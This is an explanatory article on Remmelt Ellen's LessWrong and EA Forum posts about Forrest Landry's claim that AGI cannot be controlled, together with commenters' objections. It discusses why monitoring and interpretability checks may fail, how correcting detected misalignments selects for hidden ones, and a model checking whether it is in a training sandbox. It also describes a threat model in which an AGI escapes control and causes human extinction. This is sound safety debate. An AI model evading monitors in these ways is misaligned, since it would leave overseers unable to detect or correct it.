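# Remmelt Ellen's LessWrong and EA Forum posts on Forrest Landry's argument that AGI cannot be controlled

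## How Landry's argument reached the forums, and the first posts of winter 2022–23

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that artificial general intelligence would eventually kill all humans. Few AI safety researchers had heard of him when Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp training programme, began posting the argument on LessWrong and the EA Forum in December 2022. LessWrong started in 2009 as a group blog about human rationality and has become a main venue for informal writing on AI risk. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma.

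Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can respond across many domains and take on more or less any task a person can. In a March 2023 interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (episode 181), Landry contrasted it with narrow AI, which works in a single domain such as medical questions or one factory floor. Alignment means making an AI's goals compatible with what humans want, and the control problem is the wider problem of keeping a highly capable AI's effects safe for humans. Many people who work on these problems think they are very hard but hope to solve them. Landry argues instead that if AGI comes to exist and goes on existing, it will eventually change the environment in ways that kill every human, whatever goals its makers gave it. He holds that no engineering method can prevent this, so people must not build AGI.

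Landry came to AI risk from outside the field. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile, he grew up in rural Maine, did woodworking with his father from early childhood, and founded Magic Flight, a company known for its portable vaporizer. On his Ronin Institute page, Landry lists interests in metaphysics, governance and the design of very large systems, and mentions AI risk once, in parentheses.

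Ellen says on the funding site Manifund that he began organising for effective altruism in 2015, co-founded its Dutch branch and helped launch the first AI Safety Camp. The camp is a non-profit that, according to its EA Forum entry, runs programmes for students and early-career researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI. Ellen now coordinates the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI, and no longer considers himself part of the effective altruism community.

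### How the collaboration began

Ellen described how he came to the argument in *Presumptive Listening*, a post of 27 December 2022. In about August 2021 he read a draft by Landry and felt averse to it. He found the prose ambiguous, thought Landry's confidence might be self-confirming, and could see nothing to do about the conclusion if it was right. But some of the points stayed with him. He was busy running research programmes, and summarised the argument for LessWrong only after a mutual contact, who had doubts of their own, pushed him to do it.

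In about January 2022, Landry called Ellen and they talked for three hours. Some of Landry's answers made clear sense to Ellen, but others struck him as "a word salad", with terms that Landry seemed to define circularly. Landry also dismissed many of his follow-up questions as side issues. Ellen persisted, and came to think that the definitions were sensible and had just been unfamiliar. In a later comment, he reported that after a year of intense probing he had found no unsound premise or invalid step in the core arguments.

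By the end of 2022 Ellen had tried to write seven summaries. (On his EA Forum profile he later put the number at ten or more.) Each worked only for a few patient people who could question him one to one, and he warned readers that there was no short, precise and intuitive version. He wrote that it was better to spend months on the argument, as he had. Checking it therefore took a lot of time and effort, and readers that winter had Ellen's testimony, some fragments, and links to Landry's notes to work from.

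### Nineteen posts in twenty days

Ellen's list of EA Forum posts has 19 entries between 19 December 2022 and 7 January 2023, including six on 27 December. The first was an edited chat log with the time stamps left in. Three lists followed on Christmas Eve. Ellen introduced these four posts together on LessWrong under the heading *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?* and described them as copy-pasted from his one-to-one conversations with AI safety researchers. *Presumptive Listening* and *How 'Human-Human' dynamics give way to 'Human-AI' and then 'AI-AI' dynamics* were link posts to texts on Landry's own site. Ten of the 19 posts formed a series on psychological biases.

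Landry writes in short broken lines, with hyphens and indents to mark which claim hangs from which. Ellen kept that layout in the introduction to the series, *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, which he adapted from an essay of Landry's. A passage on the private gains that may distort a risk assessment runs:

> at stake, either in the form of:
> - direct dollars (billions); or;

and then moves on to prestige. Landry used the same layout for working notes and emails, and a newcomer has to learn to read it.

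Each post in the series applied one or two familiar biases to judgments about AGI. In *Reactive devaluation* (2022), for instance, Ellen defined the bias as devaluing a proposal only because it seems to come from an adversary, then described how experts, swamped by poor messages from outsiders, form an in-crowd and then a monoculture. This mattered to Ellen because he was trying to get people to read an outsider's work. But readers can't use a list of biases to determine which side of a dispute suffers from them, and a person who has spent a year on one thinker's system is exposed to several of the biases on Landry's list. One LessWrong commenter advised Ellen to stop, or to write far fewer and better posts, and suggested that the whole series would have worked better as a single reference page.

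### The interpretability post

The chat log was the most substantial piece of that winter. It was about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained neural network by finding the parts that carry out recognisable steps of computation among its huge number of numerical weights. Neel Nanda, who had worked on this with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic, discussed several examples on the podcast AXRP (2023), including the induction head, a component that continues a pattern from earlier in a text. The hope for safety is that engineers could look inside a model and see that it is planning something its outputs conceal.

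*Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety* consists mostly of messages that Ellen sent to a friend in November 2022. The friend had suggested that people might one day understand neural networks better than brains. Ellen called mechanistic interpretability "a non-starter". He wrote that researchers inspect a system's internals, but that the harm comes from how those internals interact with their surroundings, and that the computation researchers can reverse-engineer is only a tiny part of that interaction.

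He then described two loops. In the first, a model's outputs change the world, which changes what the model's sensors take in, and the model starts to behave in ways nobody saw during testing. In the second, components' effects on the world determine which of them persist and get copied. This second loop is substrate-needs convergence. The claim is that selection among an AGI's parts drives it towards conditions that suit hardware and kill living things, and Ellen did not set it out properly until June 2023. On his account, inspecting a component cannot reveal the process that favoured it, because the component carries no record of why it survived.

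Ellen relies on two analogies for much of the explanation. He thinks parts of a network resemble pieces of a hologram. A piece of an ordinary photograph holds one detail of a scene, but a piece of a hologram holds the scene from many angles and shows a different one as the viewer tilts it. Similarly, what a part of a network does depends on what it encounters, and nobody can test it against everything it might encounter. He also compared the researcher to a student who learns that the liver filters toxins, then learns of other functions at university, and as a specialist finds that the full list has no end. The liver example also counts against the argument, since physicians treat liver disease without a complete list of what livers do.

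A list of 14 limits comes between the analogies, most of them a line or two long. Several concern scale (monitoring a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself contains). Others concern physics. Sensors have a smallest measurable increment, and a chaotic system can amplify a change below that increment into a large one. Other limits come from the theory of computation. In the podcast interview, Landry emphasized one of these, Rice's theorem, according to which no single algorithm can decide whether every possible program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. When Rutt asked whether this rules out an algorithm that checks an AI for alignment, Landry agreed that it does.

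A LessWrong commenter objected that this reasoning proves far too much. Any program with inputs and outputs has effects that depend on its surroundings, and by the commenter's count at least six of the 14 limits, perhaps nine or more, apply to all software. People understand software well enough to use it safely, so those limits can't show that neural networks are beyond useful understanding. I think the objection succeeds against those limits. Rice's theorem, for example, concerns arbitrary programs and doesn't prevent engineers from verifying specific ones.

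Ellen partly answered this in the post. Olah had compared interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program, and Ellen argued that the comparison makes the task look easier than it is: networks have far more interacting parts, no human programmer laid them out, and an AGI would change the world so much that its inputs would fall outside its training data. He also held that a self-modifying AGI would keep introducing code that is arbitrary for practical purposes, so Rice's theorem would apply again. That depends on how the system modifies itself. A system that adopted only changes it could verify would not be running arbitrary code, though Ellen would deny that such a restriction could hold for long in the physical world.

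The commenter's objection barely applies to two items on the list. The thirteenth is that training selects components by their local effects, so correcting the misalignments people can detect selects for the ones they can't. This is a real problem for anyone who trains a model against an interpretability tool, and it doesn't depend on Landry's wider theory. The last item, that AI components will persist if their effects help them continue to exist, is a short version of substrate-needs convergence.

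Another commenter objected to the title, arguing that a method contributes something if it solves some problems. Calling antibiotics a non-starter because many infections aren't bacterial, the commenter argued, would not persuade anyone who considered bacterial infections a major risk. A third commenter described checks that interpretability might make possible, such as checking whether a model intends to kill everyone or is testing if it is still in a training sandbox. This commenter thought the picture unrealistically optimistic but could not see how Ellen's arguments ruled it out.

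Ellen replied that these were about the most straightforward failures one could wish for, and gave conditions that a failure must meet before inspection could reliably catch it. The AGI's code must represent the failure explicitly, in a form that survives the lossy compression any monitoring system performs. The monitor must catch practically every instance over the long term. (Ellen wrote that the false negative rate must be virtually 100%, evidently a slip for zero.) The mechanism may be complicated but not chaotic, and it must be simpler to model than the monitoring system itself. The failure must also not occur in a self-modifying AGI. Since Ellen takes AGI to be self-modifying, this last condition excludes every case he cares about. Requiring a near-perfect catch rate also makes sense only if one miss is fatal, which is the point in dispute.

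So the post supports the claim that interpretability "is not enough" much better than the claim that it "cannot contribute". Ellen nearly granted this in the messages. He allowed that interpretability helps with narrow AI, and when the friend remarked that none of his points destroyed all the method's value for aligning AGI, he answered that they made its expected value much lower. The stronger claim follows only if one already accepts that AGI ends in extinction by a route that inspection can't affect.

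In his email at the end of the post, Landry argues that safety requires alignment, alignment requires error correction or outside incentives, and error correction requires some form of mechanistic interpretability. He concludes that because no such interpretability can stop substrate-needs convergence, it cannot supply the correction that safety requires. One of his premises is that it "has been shown" that AGI will kill all humans through this convergence, but the post doesn't demonstrate this. Unless Landry means something much broader than Olah's research programme by mechanistic interpretability, the step about error correction is also doubtful, since a thermostat corrects errors without anyone reverse-engineering the furnace.

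In another email Landry offered a more general argument that does not depend on convergence. Any control by feedback needs adequate sensing, modelling, prediction, comparison with a standard, signalling, and power to constrain the system. He held that for AGI all six fall far short of the minimum, but he did not say how to measure that minimum.

Ellen had another reason to think the research does net harm. He wrote that it would give engineers false confidence and give company leaders a marketing tool, much as oil companies use greenwashing. This could be true even if interpretability works fairly well, but it is a claim about how people in companies behave, and he offered no evidence for the comparison.

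Others shared his main technical point. In *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park had argued that the best way to predict a complex agent in an environment is usually to run it there, and that inspecting its fine-grained internals is unlikely to yield a reliable safety plan. He left room, however, for coarse-grained models that make limited but robust predictions. Ellen called the post excellent. A 2023 talk, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, argued that AGI would do much of its thinking through its environment, so anyone reasoning about it would also need a model of the environment.

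By 2025 at least one interpretability researcher, writing on the EA Forum, also no longer expected interpretability or tests of outward behaviour to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence without large breakthroughs. The researcher had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards, or even the only one. The reasons for the change came mostly from within the field, such as errors in the best available tools. But the researcher drew the opposite practical conclusion from Ellen's, arguing that interpretability gives a signal partly independent of other tests and belongs in a portfolio of imperfect defences, and that its use on the powerful systems that come before superintelligence would alone justify the investment.

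The field has not settled the matter since. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts wrote that technical progress was fast, while outsiders' reactions ranged from sceptical to dismissive. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reported that one family of techniques had generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. It also reported that researchers had given up hope of finding one true technique, and that the work was starting to feel exciting again.

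### Lists 1 to 3

If AGI can't be made safe, the remaining option is not to build it, but a friend in technical AI safety had told Ellen that they did not expect AI progress to stop. Ellen answered with List 1, *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable*. It opens with an essay by Matthijs Maas, who found a surprisingly varied record of societies delaying or forgoing technologies, including some that had looked strategically valuable and nearly inevitable. These precedents show that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is with AGI. In notes that Ellen pasted into a comment thread, Landry stressed the obstacles, writing that investors who imagine a ten-thousandfold return will fund hype that overpowers the truth. A commenter replied that people who want faster AI may simply have different goals, without being irrational.

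In List 2, Ellen responded to the friend's worry that humans could not coordinate on a ban without a world government and mass surveillance by arguing that coordinating to align an AGI would be even harder. Humans share bodily needs and a long evolutionary history with one another, but not with an AGI. Alignment is also roughly a principal–agent problem, in which you try to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests, but here the principal is all of humanity. People already fail to solve many such problems among themselves, and Ellen saw no reason why adding a more powerful and more alien agent would help. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a ban is hopeless but alignment is merely difficult, though it doesn't show that a ban is feasible.

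List 3 asks why anyone should assume at the outset that AGI safety is solvable. Ellen gave eight reasons for doubt and said plainly that they were not conclusive. The main ones are these:

- Most engineering problems that one can specify, as a combination of things one would like to have together, have no solution.
- We hear mostly about the problems that people solved, so solvability looks more common than it is.
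- Few AI safety researchers have asked whether a given danger lies beyond any theoretical limit of control. They tend to describe a threat and go straight to proposing remedies.
- Capable people have spent decades or longer on tasks that turned out to be impossible, such as building perpetual motion machines or squaring the circle. Landry calls aligned AGI a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine".

The third reason is the strongest, because it points to work that someone could do. The first depends on how one counts problems, and there is no agreed way to count them. As for the last, mathematicians settled squaring the circle by defining a solution exactly and then proving that none exists. Ellen and Landry had not yet stated the AGI control problem in a form that would allow such a proof. One LessWrong commenter started from the opposite assumption, that a problem is probably solvable if no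 theorem or law of physics forbids the solution. Ellen sent the commenter to List 3 and pointed out that they had given no reason why aligned AGI differs from perpetual motion. The commenter conceded that they had no good arguments and became more pessimistic, though Ellen had shown only that it was unsettled which side had the burden of proof.

### What readers' votes recorded

The four posts did better on the EA Forum than on LessWrong. The LessWrong figures come from a copy of Ellen's sequence page dated 18 May 2024, and the EA Forum figures come from a copy of his post list there dated 25 September 2026.

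| Post | LessWrong karma, May 2024 | EA Forum karma, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability post | −3 | 17 |
| List 1 | 6 | 24 |
| List 2 | 1 | 3 |
| List 3 | 4 | 6 |

The gap in dates probably matters little for the lists, which still had 6, 1 and 4 points on LessWrong in September 2026. Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a guide to the field Ellen had just called a non-starter, appeared the day after the lists and had 58 points. Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the same week, had 564, so hostility to the idea of restraint can't explain the difference.

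Karma reflects both agreement and judgments of the writing, and a post's timing affects it too. Ellen posted all three lists within about two minutes on the morning of 24 December. The scores show how small an audience the argument had won before some readers rejected it altogether, though they don't show whether Landry is right. In January 2024, one such reader dismissed it as "obvious crankery" in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. On the EA Forum the bias series scored between −2 and 5, and *Challenge to the notion that anything is (maybe) possible with AGI* scored lowest of the 19 posts, at −19. Ellen could get more votes when he wrote about other subjects. His LessWrong profile listed a 2025 post about American conservatives' opposition to AI at 152 karma in June 2026.

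## "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?" (June 2023)

On 2 June 2023 Ellen published *The Control Problem*, his first attempt to set out Landry's argument as one line of reasoning. He credited all the technical arguments to Landry, whom he calls his mentor, and described his own part as translation. The post defines terms and outlines how a proof might go. Ellen said he left out the formal reasoning to keep it brief.

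Ellen opens with perpetual motion, as in List 3, and adds other problems on which able people wasted years. Engineers wanted a distributed data store that stays consistent and available even when its network splits. The mathematician David Hilbert spent thirty years on a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics. By the time he declared that mathematicians would know the answers, Kurt Gödel had found the first of the theorems that ruled the programme out. Ellen suspects that controlling AGI is also impossible, but he concedes that it may not be, since flight and a rocket to the moon once looked impossible too.

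Ellen therefore suggested that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy might spend "a few million" on finding out whether the control problem has no solution before it spent hundreds of millions of dollars more on technical work that assumes one exists. It had already put tens of millions into such work. Readers can accept this modest request while rejecting everything else in the post.

A commenter pointed out that all of Ellen's examples of impossible problems were well understood, and that people had either proved them impossible or solved relaxed versions. Ellen agreed that researchers should study both. An impossibility proof excludes only the exact combination of properties it defines, and engineers can often accept slightly less. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on what Ellen means by control, AGI and staying safe.

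### The three definitions

Some researchers use "control" to mean adjusting a machine's goals, for example so that it lets people switch it off. Ellen uses it to mean correcting a machine's effects on the outside world, including unintended side effects.

Ellen redefines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery. It consists of connected components, made of hard artificial materials, that learn across many domains and run, repair and replace themselves without help from humans or other living things. A corporation or economy that automated its entire chain of production would count as AGI. He places GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a "fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI.

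By his definition, AGI stays safe if someone can guarantee an upper bound on the chance that it eventually breaches any condition that DNA-based life needs. "Eventually" means over infinite time in theory, and over decades to centuries in practice.

Under these definitions, the argument does not cover an AI that still needs people to run its chip factories, however capable it is. In a 2025 footnote, Ellen wrote that he did not expect fully autonomous AI within the next few years. The definitions also count a machine as unsafe if nobody can bound its side effects, even if its real goal is to protect people.

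### The control loop

Ellen argues that control over effects always takes the form of a feedback loop with five steps. He lists possible limits under each step, and the table gives one per step.

| Step | What the system does | A limit Ellen suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Takes in signals through its sensors | Sensors are local and miss changes below a certain size, while effects spread widely |
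| Model | Builds a model of its surroundings | It cannot model code that it will learn later from inputs it has not yet received |
| Simulate | Works out how effects will spread | In a chaotic system, tiny unmeasured differences grow into large ones |
| Compare | Checks the predicted effects against reference values | Someone must choose those values from moral assumptions that conflict |
| Correct | Acts on the world to change the effects | Processing takes time, so the correction arrives late |

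Ellen phrased the limits as questions for academics. He wrote that dozens of impossibility results "seem applicable" to the loop, but he did not derive a bound on control from any of them.

Ellen did add that the gaps multiply from one step to the next. As an illustration, if each step handles 90% of the relevant effects and failures are independent, a five-step loop handles about 59%. But the loop repeats, and a second pass can catch some of what the first missed unless the system has the same blind spots every time, so Ellen's argument requires blind spots that persist.

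Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete. He writes that what matters is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. He argues that the possible amount is small because control signals make up a tiny share of all the physical signals that a machine's parts send into the world. He says much less about the necessary amount. He says this control must be comprehensive, automatic and global, unlike a user's local control over a product. Like Landry in his email on feedback control, Ellen gives no way to measure how much control is necessary.

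Several readers replied that they had never hoped to keep control of AGI in this sense, only to give it good goals before losing control. In the comments on *The Control Problem* on the EA Forum, one reader argued that a powerful aligned agent would make conditions on Earth depend on its deliberate decisions rather than on selection. Ellen answered that the agent would need control loops to keep its effects on the outside world aligned. He seems right about that, so a limit on control also limits alignment. For example, an AI with the goal of keeping people alive must still notice when its factories are poisoning them.

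### Uncontainability and convergence

Ellen concludes from uncontainability that nobody can soundly guarantee that the chance of AGI killing everyone will stay below some acceptable percentage. Ellen draws a much stronger conclusion from convergence, that this chance approaches certainty the longer AGI persists in any form.

Uncontainability is a claim about what people can guarantee, and it could be true even if the real risk were one in a million. Ellen thinks it is reason enough never to build AGI. He appeals to the precautionary principle, arguing that there are many more ways to break the systems people depend on than to sustain them. He knew of three AI safety researchers who had written impossibility arguments of some kind, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, and he says all three argued for uncontainability. Convergence is a stronger claim, because it is a prediction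 about what will happen.

The mechanism is substrate-needs convergence, which runs as follows:

1. Every physical part wears out. An AGI that lasts must therefore make replacements, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. The parts vary. Learning produces new code, and the machinery modifies its hardware as it goes.
3. Some variants have effects on their surroundings that happen to help them survive or get copied. These variants become more common, whether or not anything in the system planned it.
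4. The parts are hardware, so the conditions that help them differ from the conditions that living bodies need.
5. The control loop misses most of these effects. The environment drifts towards what hardware needs, and humans die.

Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence the hidden complement of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same useful means. For example, an AGI might acquire more computing hardware to improve its predictions. Instrumental convergence happens through planning, so changing the plans might prevent it. Substrate-needs convergence happens through selection on components that need not have any plans, and it would affect even an AGI with benign goals.

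His analogy is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cat urine. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reaches its next host. The rat can't stop the parasite, despite being far more capable. Ellen says the analogy is flawed because variants inside an AGI could help the rest of the system reproduce. In evolutionary terms, he writes, the parasites would be the humans who hold the AGI back for their own benefit.

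Ellen uses temperature to show how the needs differ. Manufacturers heat silicon above 1400 ºC to melt it, and computation runs best in extreme cold. A human body would burn at furnace temperature, its cells burst if the water in them freezes, and it needs surroundings near room temperature for its whole life. (The post gives the 1400 ºC figure for silicon dioxide, which melts at a higher temperature. Ellen correctly gives it for silicon in *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, from September 2025.)

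Chip manufacturers already melt silicon inside furnaces while their staff work in ordinary rooms. Ellen anticipated this objection, warning that temperature and pressure are misleading examples because people can measure and control them locally. He said that innumerable other conditions would escape control, but named none in the post. Those he mentioned to a commenter, such as low oxygen and toxic chemicals, are also measurable.

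Ellen also argues that chemically inert parts would both tolerate and need a much wider range of conditions than people can withstand. Inertness implies only the tolerance. That tolerance means machines could do without a habitable Earth, which is alarming, but it doesn't make the Earth uninhabitable.

### How fast?

Landry estimates that selection among an AGI's components would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in under 500 years. Life took about 3.7 billion years to get from its origin to a species that was causing a mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons why machines would be so much quicker:

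- They would start with functions that people had already assembled, in software, infrastructure and training data.
- Code spreads across standardised hardware without anyone having to move much matter around.
- Factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, while humans take decades to reproduce.
- The present Earth is so far from what hardware needs that the machines would change it in much larger steps.

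These are decent reasons to expect machine evolution to outpace biology, but the figure of 500 years doesn't follow from them. The first three would also speed up any system meant to keep the machines safe.

Ellen returned to the estimate in July 2025, in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, where he gave the time as "at most hundreds of years". He said that calculating actual rates was beyond his expertise. Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg had planned to go through some of the reasoning at a workshop, but other discussions distracted them.

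For support, Ellen pointed to technology's energy use, which he said had grown exponentially for about a thousand years. If that growth continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The same growth would doom a civilisation that never built AGI, so the extrapolation can't be used to show how fast hardware evolves.

### From most effects to the lethal ones

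Even if an AGI could not control most of the effects of its own parts, as Ellen argues, concluding that it could not control the lethal ones requires a further premise. The danger depends on which effects escape control rather than how many. Most of what any machine does to its surroundings is harmless, and a controller can ignore it. The operator of a dam, for example, keeps a valley from flooding without knowing the path of most of the water.

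*The Control Problem* gives a partial answer in a footnote about error correction, and *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* gives a fuller one. Both take the interpretability post's point that correction selects for whatever it misses and apply it to lethal effects. This is a much better argument than the one from sheer numbers. It means that the effects that slip through are disproportionately the kinds that correction tends to miss, much as the bacteria left after antibiotics are disproportionately the resistant ones.

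The argument still requires that such effects exist, that they can kill everyone, that they help the components that cause them, that those components pass them on, and that no controller can stop them. Selection can only work on variants that arise. A change that kills all humans would at some stage have to appear in air, water, food, heat or disease across the whole planet, where it would be hard to miss. For Ellen's conclusion to hold, the controller must notice too late or be unable to act once it has noticed.

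Ellen might say that this is what usually happens. He asked one commenter to consider why humans can't instruct all humans to stop contributing to climate change. But people detected and modelled climate change decades ago, and have failed to stop it mostly because their interests conflict. An AGI with many competing parts might also fail to coordinate, but most of the limits in Ellen's table concern sensing and prediction.

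### The exchange over logical necessity

The longest discussion under the LessWrong post was with a commenter whom Ellen later called Mitchell. Mitchell liked the ecological perspective, and thought that machines' physical needs might predict their long-run behaviour better than their current purposes do. But Mitchell thought Ellen had described "a scenario that is plausible" rather than a necessary outcome, and that claiming to have shown unsolvability weakened the case. Mitchell argued that machines could leave Earth, for example, and that evolution has produced symbiosis before.

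Ellen replied that expecting machines to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. A population does not decide as a unit, so some members would stay where the resources were and multiply. Ellen added that past symbiosis among organic creatures showed little about symbiosis between organic and artificial ones.

Mitchell then asked why people can toilet-train an infant but could not persuade a superintelligent civilisation to keep off the Earth. Ellen replied with seven points, including that infants depend on adults and descend from ancestors whom selection favoured for listening to adults, whereas an AGI would depend on nobody. Ellen also argued that a small fraction of disobedient machines could end civilisation, while a disobedient infant makes only a local mess. Mitchell granted that AIs have no such evolutionary history, but noted that alignment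 research aims to supply by design what evolution supplied to children. Mitchell concluded that these were at best arguments for "practical unsolvability", not for unsolvability in principle.

Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development. That is true, so his policy does not depend on the problem being logically unsolvable. But a practical argument requires estimates of how likely failure is and how hard it would be to prevent, and Ellen had designed the post to avoid needing them.

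Mitchell next offered India's cattle as a case of a more intelligent species restraining itself, since Hindus have refused for thousands of years to eat an animal they could easily exploit. Ellen objected that a few thousand years is short by the standards of human evolution, that cows and people need nearly the same environment, and that some Indians do slaughter cows. He wrote that restraint among machines would have to hold at virtually 100% to prevent extinction. He found quick counterexamples unhelpful and said he would not answer another.

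As the discussion continued, Mitchell suggested massively redundant safeguards, which would all have to fail at once. Ellen said that redundancy works for systems like aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect, but that a learning system keeps changing in ways its original safeguards do not cover. Mitchell then said that one could surely describe toy worlds in which a mind does control its own evolution, and asked which feature of the real world rules this out for every possible mind.

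Ellen answered that there is a "fundamental inequality" between evolution, which works through all the physical effects of the machinery, and control, which works only through the few it can sense and compute. This repeats the argument from numbers. Ellen also reported that one reader of the exchange thought he had asserted, more than proved, that evolutionary pressure would overwhelm control.

### Later versions

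In December 2023 Ellen reposted the passage on substrate-needs convergence almost unchanged, under the title *The convergent dynamic we missed*. A commenter suggested several ways an aligned superintelligence could avoid this convergence. It could move to a biological substrate, or keep many copies of itself that check one another's software and deactivate any corrupted copy. If nothing worked, it could recognize that Ellen's argument was correct and shut itself down.

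Ellen replied that a system made of living tissue would no longer be artificial, and that methods for correcting flipped bits do not work for errors in how a whole industrial system behaves. He also thought it reckless to stake all life on Earth on an AGI understanding the argument and acting on it. The commenter had only wanted to show that a way out might exist, which is enough to cast doubt on a claim of strict impossibility. Ellen's warning is reasonable practical advice, but it does not remove that doubt.

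In June 2023 Ellen complained about the phrase "solvable in principle", writing that nobody should rely on it without a derivation from sound premises. In January 2025 he asked LessWrong readers what they meant when they applied the phrase to alignment.

Remmelt Ellen spent much of that summer writing about evolution. His LessWrong profile shows the long July post at 13 karma and two short follow-ups, from August and September, at 7 and 17. In the August post, *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, he complained that alignment researchers treat evolution as a crude algorithm running inside a computer, when it is a physical process that runs through everything the machinery does. He wrote that they also expect machine evolution to be slow because biological evolution was, and that they have narrowed "control" to mean constraining an AI's goals, which a control engineer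 would find confusing.

These posts answer one common objection fairly well. A commenter noted in July that computers routinely copy software perfectly, which leaves the source of variation unclear. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* Ellen agrees that machines can easily correct copying errors, but he argues that new variants would come from learning, which constantly changes code and does so non-randomly. He also counts the physical configuration of the hardware as a kind of code, so that even a single AI with no rivals contains a population for selection to act on. He concludes that this population "tends to converge" on needs that are lethal to humans, a milder claim than in the 2023 post, which said that it necessarily would.

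The July post also contains a new regress argument. A controller that keeps up with a learning AI must keep learning as well, so it needs a controller too. One reader of *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* proposed stopping the regress with an unchanging core, protected by redundancy, that directs adaptive systems. Ellen thinks constraints reliable enough to trust would also limit how well the system could adapt, perhaps so much that it never became fully autonomous. The reader found that sensible as an intuition, but wanted to know where the trade-off lies and whether the limits begin at a level that matters.

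Another reader called the July post Ellen's clearest and most persuasive statement so far. The reader agreed that a very large system would, given a very long time, end up with AIs optimised purely for their own propagation. But they expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AIs so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Ellen asked what counts as an error in a system that is always learning, since there is no fixed original to compare it with. That is a hard question for anyone who hopes to build such a controller, but it doesn't answer the reader's point that selection would be weak.

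## "What if Alignment is Not Enough?" (March 2024) and other writers' summaries

Two other writers published summaries of Landry's argument that a newcomer could read in one sitting. Roman Yen summarised one of Landry's dialogues for a lay audience in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* (2023). Will Petillo then broke the argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), drawing on Yen's summary, Ellen's June 2023 post and two conversations.

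Petillo wrote the post, and Ellen helped edit it to check that it described the theory accurately. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true. He noted that some researchers claimed it was provable, but he aimed only to show that it is plausible, which takes much less space. He added that he had become less sceptical as he understood the argument better.

### Yen's barrier

Landry's dialogue is called *No People as Pets*. Yen's summary starts with the argument that living things and self-reproducing machines would need separate environments, because carbon compounds mostly react between about −100 and 500 ºC and silicon compounds between about 500 and 3000 ºC.

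Yen's summary adds the idea of a barrier between people and the machines. Only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and they could never let it fail, because one gap might admit a self-replicating machine that used up the matter life depends on. Yen then asks what people could offer the machines in return. He says all human trade comes down to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and that machines would need none of these from us. He concludes they would have no reason to keep the barrier up.

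A reader called Linda replied that this does not address alignment, because if someone managed to build an AI that cared about people, nobody would have to pay it to protect them. She also asked why anyone would build the AI that Yen had defined, which has no limits on the decisions it can make.

In the comments on *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Landry answered that alignment itself depends on metabolism, or how an agent takes in and uses energy. He wrote that agents with similar metabolisms become more aligned over time and agents with different ones drift apart. But wolves and sheep have very similar metabolisms and have not become aligned. To show that a carbon-based AGI could still be dangerous, Yen points out that humans outcompeted chimpanzees despite all the biology they share, which is also a counterexample to Landry's claim.

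### Petillo's nine steps

Petillo's version drops the trade argument and starts from the case Linda asked about, in which the makers succeed in aligning their AI. He defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI that can shape world events and maintain itself. He pictures an ASI as a population of components and makes no assumption about whether there would be one or several ASIs.

| Step | Claim | Role |
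|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings | Premise |
| 2 | Machinery that modifies itself has effects that even an ASI cannot foresee | Premise |
| 3 | Some of its parts will come to favour growth more than the ASI intended | Premise |
| 4 | Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals | Premise |
| 5 | Protecting the original goals from selection takes more control than any system can have | Premise |
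| 6 | Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently gradually replace the others | Conclusion from 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Digital machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Premise |
| 8 | Self-sustaining machines outcompete living things | Premise |
| 9 | An ASI eventually destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with | Final conclusion |

Petillo discusses step 6 together with step 3, but step 6 works as an intermediate conclusion. He calls step 7 uncontroversial, citing the heat and deadly chemicals used to make silicon wafers. This example has the same weakness as Ellen's about temperature, because people don't have to live in the factories.

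Petillo explained in a comment that he grants initial alignment because an unaligned ASI would probably kill everyone anyway, for reasons unrelated to this theory. In his account of standard alignment thinking, four things must go right. Developers must know how to give an ASI goals reliably and how to pick goals that they would accept. They must also choose goals that suit humanity as a whole, and nobody may replace the safe system with an unsafe one. The theory adds a fifth condition, that an initially safe system must stay safe at scale and over the long term.

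The fifth condition is reasonable whether or not Landry is right, and a plan without it would be incomplete. But according to the theory, the chance of meeting it is zero.

### Step 5

A commenter named step 5 as the main crux, and Ellen agreed. Petillo accepted that the conclusion fails if this step is false.

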